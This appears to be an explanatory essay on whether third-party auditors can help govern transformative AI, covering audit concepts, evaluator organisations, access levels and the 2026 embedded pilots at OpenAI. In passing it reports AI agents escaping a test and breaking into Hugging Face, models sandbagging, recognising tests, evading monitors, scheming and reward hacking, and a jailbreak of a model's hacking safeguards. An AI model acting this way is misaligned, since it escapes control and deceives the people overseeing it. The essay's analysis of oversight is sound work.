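# Can third-party AI auditors help govern transformative AI?

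## Auditors, evaluators and transformative AI

A third-party AI auditor is an outside organisation that examines an AI model, or the company that built it, and reports on whether the company's safety claims are accurate. In 2026 these organisations ranged from non-profits with a few dozen staff to the consulting firm Accenture. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2026 auditors were still in what CNBC (2026) called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry. Then it emerged that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their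 companies.

An auditor can make powerful AI safer only if the auditor sees the relevant facts, recognises the problem in them and reports it, and somebody with power over the developer then acts on the report. If any of these steps fails, the audit reassures the public but does little else.

### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, brought the term into use in 2016 when he explained the foundation's reasons for funding work on AI risk. His definition depends on the size of the change a system causes, so a system could qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at every task.

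No test result shows that a model is transformative, because the effect depends on what people do with it and becomes visible only afterwards. Auditors therefore assess things they can measure now, such as whether a model can hack into a computer network. They also choose which models to examine by comparing them with other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal, defines a general-purpose system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier model in this sense may fall well short of transformative. The hope is that auditors who gain experience with today's frontier models will be ready if a later one proves transformative.

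### One claim about a weapon

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon.

An *evaluation* is any activity that measures or describes what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how its developer operates. For example, an evaluator might ask the model about laboratory steps that untrained people fail at, and report that it answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly. The score does not establish whether that result is reassuring.

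*Verification* starts with a claim and checks whether it is true. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, describes several ways for an outsider to do this. One is to rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring. Another is to review the design, for example to see whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general microbiology. A reviewer can also check the reasoning from the results to the conclusion for gaps, such as treating a lack of evidence for a risk as evidence that the risk is absent. These methods catch different mistakes. A reviewer who only reads the design will miss a bug in the scoring code, and rerunning a badly designed test will reproduce its flaws.

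A verifier would also find the claim ambiguous. "Cannot help" might mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but the public version refuses to share it. Under the second reading, a copy without the refusals, such as a stolen one or one the developer uses internally, makes the claim false even if the public version always refuses.

An *audit* is a wider, systematic examination in which a qualified outside party uses evidence to state whether claims are accurate or standards are met. An auditor of the weapon claim would want the test results and also ask which version of the model the developer tested, whether it ran other tests and left out those with unwelcome results, who approved the release, and how well the company guards the model against theft. Brundage and colleagues insist on this wider view because harm can come from parts of a company that no test of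 a model covers. They call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error".

*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves. Two auditors could both write "we found nothing to contradict the claim", one after a week of putting questions to the public version of an AI system and the other after months with the company's internal records. The second auditor's statement deserves more trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell such cases apart.

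People commonly use "auditor" and "evaluator" interchangeably. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, describes AI evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". This usage obscures most of the distinctions above, and "on behalf of" raises the question of whom an auditor works for.

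### Three parties and a standard

Any audit involves a company, an auditor and the people who rely on the result. The accounting profession's international standards call them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives the example of a person buying a vacuum cleaner, who relies on a laboratory having tested the battery so that it does not catch fire. The buyer could not run that test and never meets the laboratory. For frontier AI, the people who rely on an audit include business customers, investors, insurers and legislators, as well as members of the public who never chose to use the product but would be harmed if it went wrong.

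Without that third party, the arrangement is closer to consultancy. Much outside work on AI models is of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's list of uses for outsiders includes "supplementation", in which a developer borrows expertise or extra staff for its own assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes another case, one of the agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse OpenAI's models during training, and the "primary audience" for their work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, so outsiders get some benefit. But the work serves the developer first, which is fine as long as nobody mistakes it for an audit.

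An audit also needs criteria, the standards or rules the auditor uses to judge what it finds. Accountants have accounting rules. For the weapon claim, somebody has to decide who counts as a novice, how much help is too much, and whether to compare the model with a search engine or with no help at all. An auditor can take criteria from the developer's own policies, from regulation or from good industry practice. The choice matters because a developer that sets itself an easy rule can pass an honest audit. Brundage and colleagues compared several leading AI companies' written policies with the risks they think audits should cover, and found that the policies fully covered only information security. They only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence.

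### How a test result is supposed to trigger safeguards

The most important policies here are safety frameworks, in which developers set out and publish their own rules for which capabilities call for which safeguards. Most work roughly as the Frontier Model Forum describes.

The developer first names a capability it considers dangerous, such as substantially helping someone develop a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company's own staff test whether each new model crosses that threshold. If it does not, the framework requires no special safeguards for that danger. If it does, the developer must add them, for example by making the public version decline certain requests. Staff then assess whether the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed with training or release.

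A *capability audit* is an outside check on the first of these assessments. The auditor measures the dangerous capability independently, or checks the developer's measurement, and reports whether the model is above or below the threshold. The audit doesn't cover what the model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything dangerous, or how the company is run. Outsiders can examine these too, but need other methods.

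In this scheme, understating a model's capabilities is a worse error than overstating them. An overstatement makes the developer pay for safeguards it did not need, but after an understatement the second assessment never starts, and no later step is designed to catch the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders who cannot repeat every test focus on results that are surprising or close to a threshold, such as when a model narrowly misses the line for autonomous AI research. This seems sensible, but a badly designed test can also place a dangerous model well below the threshold, and checking results near the threshold would not catch that error. The Forum, which is an industry body, also largely lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they look.

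### Who does the work

The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to start it, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. She first ran it as ARC Evals, a project within the Alignment Research Center, and it became a separate organisation in December 2023. METR says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It had 20 employees in March 2024 and, by CNBC's count, fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

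METR's income has grown faster than its staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In October of that year RAND (2024), the research institute, announced a commitment of about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, for joint work by RAND and METR on testing models before release. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That is more than five times what it received in 2024, although commitments are not directly comparable with a year's contributions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. It does accept free use of their products, which METR itself considers an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

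Several other non-profits work alongside it. Transluce is due to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training. A group like SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, would examine the weapon claim. Redwood Research studies the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its people would spend four months inside OpenAI as a step towards becoming embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer with access to its internal systems.

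The commercial firms do different kinds of work. Vals AI builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Irregular, a security company, tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, for its first embedded evaluators and is paying for their work. Booz Allen, the defence contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes. AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded in January 2026, is often mentioned alongside these firms, but it works on standards for audits and does no auditing. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13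 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years.

Governments test models too. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 that let the American institute test new models before and after release. Public and private testing overlap, however. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported in February 2025 that the institute had authorised Scale AI, which mainly sells training data to AI developers, to assess models on its behalf.

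All of this is tiny compared with the resources of the companies being examined. According to CNBC, the leading developers have each raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people. METR's best half-year of fundraising is about a third of one per cent of $20 billion, the least that "tens of billions" can mean. Money alone would not close the gap quickly, because the work requires people who understand both the technology and how organisations govern themselves, and the developers often hire such people away, as Kahn notes.

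### How much of it is auditing

Many of the "auditing firms" in news reports are non-profits, and few of their engagements would count as audits in other industries. Brundage and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their sense "does not yet exist". Most evaluators had the same access as any ordinary user. They tested a model once, usually paid little attention to the company behind it, and worked under confidential contracts with varying terms. Brundage and colleagues named METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the closest things to an audit, and placed it at the lowest of their four levels. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so this assessment comes partly from evaluators themselves.

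Some work in late 2026 came closer to auditing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, as auditors do in other fields. But there are still no agreed criteria. When Anthropic announced the Accenture arrangement, it conceded that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In the same month, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent evaluators.

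METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic was an evaluation with unusually deep access, but it was not an audit. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). No agreed standard states how fast a developer may go, so METR had no common rule by which to pass or fail Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would follow with its own analysis of where it stood against its safety framework, which Anthropic wrote itself.

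## The case for private auditors and the premises it needs

Much of the evidence about whether an AI system is safe is confidential, and the developers who hold it have reasons to judge their own work favorably. Governments lack the staff and speed to do all the checking. Brundage and colleagues conclude that private auditors should do most of it, under public supervision. Secrecy and self-interest don't by themselves show that the auditors should be private, since a government inspector could read the same confidential files and has no product to sell.

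### Why outsiders need to look inside

Brundage and colleagues think that even if developers published more than they do now, publication alone would leave outsiders unable to judge the most serious risks. A developer may run its most dangerous system only inside the company, where customers can't test it. It may also have a good reason to withhold a detailed account of how its model could help someone build a biological weapon, because that account would be useful to anyone trying to build one. And a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test, which is hard to detect from its answers alone.

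Companies also have self-interested reasons for secrecy. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers says that information the developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The need for confidentiality is therefore a reason to give an auditor access, but it doesn't determine how much the auditor should then keep secret.

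A developer's own staff can miss problems because people who build a system together tend to share blind spots, and some keep their doubts to themselves. The company also wants to release the product, so managers may press the safety team to test less or approve sooner. As evidence that outsiders help, Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is decent evidence for outside testing, but it doesn't support the claim that the testers should be private, since both institutes were public bodies.

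Audits could also help AI buyers, since a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one at lower cost. If buyers could see who had passed a serious audit, the careful developer would earn some return on its spending. Brundage argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that audits make sense even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology like electricity, which gave rise to an industry of safety testers. Insurers would benefit too, and one with a stake in the argument, the AI Underwriting Company, helps fund AVERI and has staff among Brundage's co-authors.

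Private auditing works best if nearly every developer takes part. Audits take time and money, so if only the careful developers submit to them, those developers fall behind and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

### Private firms or government inspectors

The practical reason for private auditors is that frontier models change quickly and take specialised knowledge to test, and most governments struggle to hire and keep people who have it. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. Brundage and colleagues also give a political reason. Governments will regulate AI and use it for national security anyway, so having them audit it too would concentrate a lot of power in one place.

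Proponents of private auditors still want government to set minimum standards, decide who is qualified to audit and punish negligent auditors, roughly as it does in financial auditing. Brundage's model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American non-profit set up after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s to inspect the auditors of listed companies. He thinks a version for AI could pay its staff more than government does and still have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

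The shortage of experts is a weaker argument for private auditors than it looks. Most of the PhDs Hatheway mentions are going to companies that sell AI, so non-profit evaluators have to compete for them just as governments do. Governments have also managed to hire specialists for other dangerous technologies. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing in nine high-risk industries, mostly in the United States. They put the public auditing staff at about 1,800 in aviation and 1,200 for medical devices, and estimated that 70 to 90 per cent were technical specialists. Scaled to the American AI industry of 2024, which had revenue of $25 billion, the aviation figure is 600 to 900 people.

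No private evaluator is close to that size. Stein and colleagues assume that a single threat could need up to a dozen auditors, and at that rate METR's entire staff could examine about four threats at a time. They acknowledge that their estimates are rough, but the estimates suggest that this workforce doesn't already exist in the private sector and that somebody will have to build it.

Stein and colleagues also looked at how the nine industries divide auditing between public and private bodies. Public bodies do more of it where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the evidence is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. In aviation, government staff help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government supervision. Stein and colleagues did not measure which arrangement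 catches more problems.

They describe the typical strengths of three kinds of outside auditor as follows, in an idealised form.

| | Public body | Auditor appointed by a public body | Auditor chosen by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Answers to the public | Needs to do good work to be chosen again | Tempted to be lenient to be chosen again |
| Staff and money | Slow to change | Slow, because of public tendering | Flexible |
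| Competence | Can build it if the public cares about the risk | Specialist | Specialist |
| Access | Legal mandate and security clearances | Depends on clearance | Depends on clearance |

For AI, they recommend that public bodies or their appointed specialists run the tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Supervised private auditors could review a company's management and security, and run standardised tests without that access. They would let a company choose its own auditor only where the risk is well understood and the test is standard. Neither condition holds when the claim being checked is that a model can't help a novice build a biological weapon.

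This is the real disagreement between Stein and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues, who would let private auditors do the deep tests too. Stein and colleagues seem to have the better case where a mistake could kill many people, although a private specialist working for a public body would give both sides much of what they want.

Private firms also can't compel anyone. Developers choose their evaluators, and a contract that Reuters saw barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A government can compel a developer if it has the legal authority. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) describes an example. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and in one case got it to write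 code that exploited a software flaw. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut off everyone.

The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and CAISI, the government's testing centre, and added a filter that detects the reported trick. Private researchers had found the flaw, but it took a government order to remove the models from sale.

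The case also shows why people worry about that power. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), Anthropic complained that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was also already in a dispute with the administration. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the defence secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March, and that a federal judge later suspended the label. This makes the argument against concentrating power in government easier to take seriously, though it doesn't prove that the June order was a reprisal.

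Private auditors lack legal power, and so does a government tester without a statute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can turn it away much as it could turn away METR. The White House's plans for reviewing models would not necessarily have let anyone block a release, and Hatheway objected that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight.

### How audits might make AI safer

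Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes five kinds of audit, which apply at different points between a developer's plans and a system's effects on the world. Audits of the training plan come first and could prevent a dangerous system from being built. System evaluations test for dangerous abilities and for signs of misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Deployment auditors ask who should get to use the system and with what tools, such as internet access. Security auditors check whether someone could steal the system or it could escape. Governance auditors examine how developers and regulators make decisions.

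Apollo's most ambitious claim is that system evaluations could let developers improve their safety methods by trial and error, as engineers normally do. Without evaluations, a developer might discover that a system is misaligned only when it causes an accident, possibly a catastrophic one, so the developer's safety methods would have to work the first time. If evaluators could catch misaligned systems beforehand, the developer could see a method fail and try another. This depends on evaluators being hard to fool. Apollo accepts that auditing will not work if capabilities jump suddenly and produce systems that can deceive evaluators despite every available technique.

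Audits also have less direct benefits. An audit showing that a model has superhuman hacking abilities might persuade legislators to act. An audit might also delay a release and give safety researchers more time. Auditors who work with several developers can pass on good practices that competitors would not share with each other.

Apollo, which does audits itself, sets demanding conditions for them. It wants regulators to choose the auditors and particular results to trigger particular actions. It concedes that "there is not much point in doing audits" if the recommendations don't lead to safer behaviour.

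### The chance that an audit works

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes her wording, and *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) calls her definition one of the two that researchers cite most.

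This definition usefully separates two ways of failing. An auditor may miss the breach, or may find it and keep quiet, perhaps to avoid losing the client's fees. The other common definition is broader. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, define higher audit quality as greater assurance of high financial reporting quality, and point out that it also depends on the company's own systems. Similarly, any auditor will find it hard to audit an AI developer well if the developer keeps poor records of its tests.

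DeAngelo's definition ends with the report. That is often enough for investors, who can read it and sell their shares. People at risk from a biological weapon have nothing to sell, so for them it matters whether the developer acts. An AI auditor also has to choose where to look, because the danger might lie in the model, in the company's security or in a system that only employees use. This gives four steps:

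P(problem corrected) = P(auditor looks at the right thing) × P(detects the problem, if looking) × P(reports it, if detected) × P(company changes course, if told)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auditor looks in the right place 60 per cent of the time, detects half of the problems there, and reports 80 per cent of those, and that the company acts on 40 per cent of the reports. The audit would then lead the company to correct about ten out of 100 serious problems (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.096).

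Raising the lowest probabilities can improve the result most. If the company acted on 80 per cent of reports instead of 40, the result would double to 0.192. Raising the chance that the auditor reports from 80 per cent to 100 would increase it only to 0.12, an improvement of a quarter. Reporting still matters in practice. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. If such control cut the chance of reporting to 20 per cent, restoring it to 80 would multiply the result by four.

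One cause can lower several of the numbers at once. For example, an auditor who hopes for another contract may avoid awkward subjects, give the developer the benefit of the doubt and soften the report. The product of the numbers can also overstate the auditor's contribution, since the developer might have found some of those ten problems anyway.

It leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects an audit may fix a problem beforehand or take more care to avoid it, leaving the auditor nothing to find. Apollo thinks the existence of auditors may by itself make AI slightly safer. If the prospect of an audit prevented 20 of the 100 problems, it would do twice as much good as the audit does in the example.

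The product also leaves out false reassurance. In the example, 76 of the 100 problems never reach a report. Customers who read a clean report may trust the system more than they should, and the developer may do less safety work of its own.

### Three meanings of "contribute"

Whether correcting ten problems in 100 is a good result depends on what people want auditors to achieve. The least demanding aim is to inform decisions. For that, the auditor must look in the right place, detect the problem and report it, and a reader must get the report in time and be able to tell how much confidence it deserves. Nobody needs power over the developer, because an insurer can respond by raising its price and a legislator by drafting a bill. Often the reader is the developer itself. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, describes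 evaluations as part of a cycle of testing and fixing that comes before a developer decides whether to release a model. In the example, 24 of the 100 problems would reach a reader.

A more demanding aim is to change what the developer does. The developer needs a motive to change, such as pressure from customers, its own published policy or fear of a lawsuit. It also needs to know what to do, and Apollo admits that auditors can often show a system is unsafe without being able to say how to repair it. The change must also remove the danger, not just the bad test result. Anthropic says its new filter stops the reported trick in more than 99 per cent of test cases, but that result is weak evidence about tricks nobody has reported yet.

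Stopping a dangerous activity requires the most. Someone must be able to overrule the developer even when a halt would cost it a great deal of money, and the auditor must deliver evidence that can survive a challenge, in time for someone to act on it. It helps if the developer has agreed in advance which results will lead to which actions, as Stein and colleagues recommend. The power to intervene must also apply at the stage where the danger arises. The order against Anthropic came three days after launch and restricted who could use finished models. If the danger arose during training, someone would need the power to halt the training.

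Apollo wants regulators to have the power to enforce safety standards on developers. Brundage wants public supervision of auditors but doubts that government approval before release will often, if ever, be right for AI. Requiring approval would make the developer argue its case before release, instead of leaving the government to notice a danger and order a halt. In the September 2026 White House accord, executives of six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord was voluntary and did not say how the reviews should work, so auditors could inform developers and perhaps change their conduct, but had no power to stop them.

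## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, unless a law gives the auditor its own powers. That may be only the chat window any customer uses, or it may include the model's inner workings and the company's internal records.

### From the chat window to the company's records

The simplest kind of access lets an auditor send the model requests and read its answers. To check the claim that a model can't help a novice build a biological weapon, an auditor could ask it hundreds of questions about laboratory work. One dangerous answer may disprove the claim, but even if every answer is harmless, the claim could still be false, because a different wording might have produced a dangerous one. The auditor also can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it.

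A developer can help auditors by giving them a copy of the model without its refusals, or checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams have tested early checkpoints of its models before release since GPT-4. Their tests of GPT-5 covered hacking, planning laboratory work and the model's ability to deceive its overseers, among other things.

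An auditor learns more by seeing how the model arrives at an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, in a text called the chain of thought. Developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. The raw text sometimes reveals that a model has recognised a test and is behaving well for that reason.

The developer can also share the model's probabilities. A language model builds its reply in small pieces, and at each step it calculates how likely every possible next piece is. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries and otherwise refuses. If customers make the request a million times, they will get about 1,000 answers. An auditor who asks 100 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of getting one (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095), but an auditor who sees the probabilities may notice after a single request that the opening words of an answer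 have a small chance of appearing.

Deeper access covers the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. With this access, an auditor can train the model further until it stops refusing requests, then test its knowledge. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity while it runs, for purposes such as looking for signs of deception. The auditor can do all of this on the developer's own machines, without taking a copy of the weights. But the science of interpreting a model's internal activity is young, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none.

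Even with complete access to a model, an auditor can't see what the company does with it. To learn that, the auditor needs documents, logs of what the company's AI agents did, records of how the company used its computing power, and conversations with staff. Policies describe what employees should do, logs show some of what happened, and employees may be able to explain why a log is missing.

Who selects the records matters a great deal. Suppose a developer's agents have produced a million transcripts, and 50 of them show an agent evading its monitors. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the developer chooses the 10,000, nobody outside the company can calculate that chance.

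Auditors need time as well. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents.

Until recently, outside testers often examined only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer uses the model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use, as on the model itself. And a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same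 access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument about internal use still seems right to me, because a test shortly before release can't prevent accidents during earlier internal use.

### What the assurance levels promise

An auditor with excellent access to one part of a company can still misjudge the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of an AI agent's sabotage attempts in a test, but the company runs it on only half of its agents. If all the agents misbehave equally often, the company will catch only 47.5 per cent of attempts (0.95 × 0.5). An auditor who examined only the monitor would correctly report the 95 per cent figure but mislead readers about how much sabotage the company catches.

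To avoid such errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. They accept that a single audit may be narrower, as long as the audits together cover all three.

Their AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit that mostly concerns a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. For the weapon claim, the auditor might test a model the company supplied and read the company's account of its own tests. The auditor could find a badly designed test or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

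At AAL-2 the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. The auditor of the weapon claim might compare the company's report with the raw results and interview the people who ran the tests, and so discover that someone had left out an unfavourable result. Brundage and colleagues thought the leading developers should aim for AAL-2 soon.

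Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at these levels would rely on fewer assumptions and would examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, where the checking would be continuous. Brundage and colleagues wanted the leading developers to try out AAL-3 and later AAL-4 with auditors, and philanthropists, governments and the companies to fund the research still needed.

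The lower levels can catch errors because an honest mistake usually leaves evidence. If an employee adds up the test scores wrongly, the correct scores are still in the file. But a company that wants to deceive its auditor can remove the file, supply a weaker model than the one it uses, or tell staff what to say. The auditor may then find no inconsistencies, because all the evidence comes from the company.

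To rule out deception, an auditor would need evidence that a company can't falsify. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, but its records account for only 6.4 million, including idle time. The missing 800,000 could be a bookkeeping mistake or an undisclosed training run. A dishonest company could hide the gap by overstating how much computing went to serving customers, so the auditor would need measurements that the company can't alter as well as its records. The auditor would need the same sort of evidence about the company's models, data and decisions.

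A longer audit doesn't necessarily reach a higher level. An auditor could spend a year reading documents that the company chose and still have to trust its choice. But duration matters because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. They propose periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after a major release or incident, and automated checks on the parts that change fastest.

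### The pilots at OpenAI

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that stayed on the premises.

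Even this limited access let the evaluators find several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

On 16 November OpenAI announced four more pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It promised the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro), including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The terms vary considerably between the four organisations.

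Apollo Research's team of six will spend its four months investigating subversion, its term for models covertly working against their developers. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will test: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and people could detect the reasoning behind it. A serious failure of any one would matter even if the other three held. For example, if training encouraged subversion, the model might learn to hide it from the tests.

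Apollo can see relevant code and datasets and query checkpoints from the middle of training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can also see records of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The records include the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. They are useful for Apollo's first claim because an evaluator can check whether the model earned rewards for deceptive behaviour.

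OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is valuable, but Apollo may find it hard to tell whether a refusal on security grounds is justified without seeing the withheld information.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that the team had skipped a test and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.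 The rule protects OpenAI against mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence about its own conduct.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding looks bad. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect what they can conclude.

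**METR** has a narrower assignment. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can query relevant checkpoints and see the run's monitoring records and records of the model's attempts at tasks. METR decides what to search for and which experiments to try. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope at the time of the announcement. METR refuses money from developers and says it takes none from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*.

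**Transluce** has given the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks, from early December 2026 into January 2027. They will review the tests OpenAI uses after training to detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended.

Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought. It also gets a selection of OpenAI's tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. It can run some of its own tests. Transluce can request more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish what it asked for and what it got.

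OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing, devices and workspace but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce can take disagreements with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go directly to the committee.

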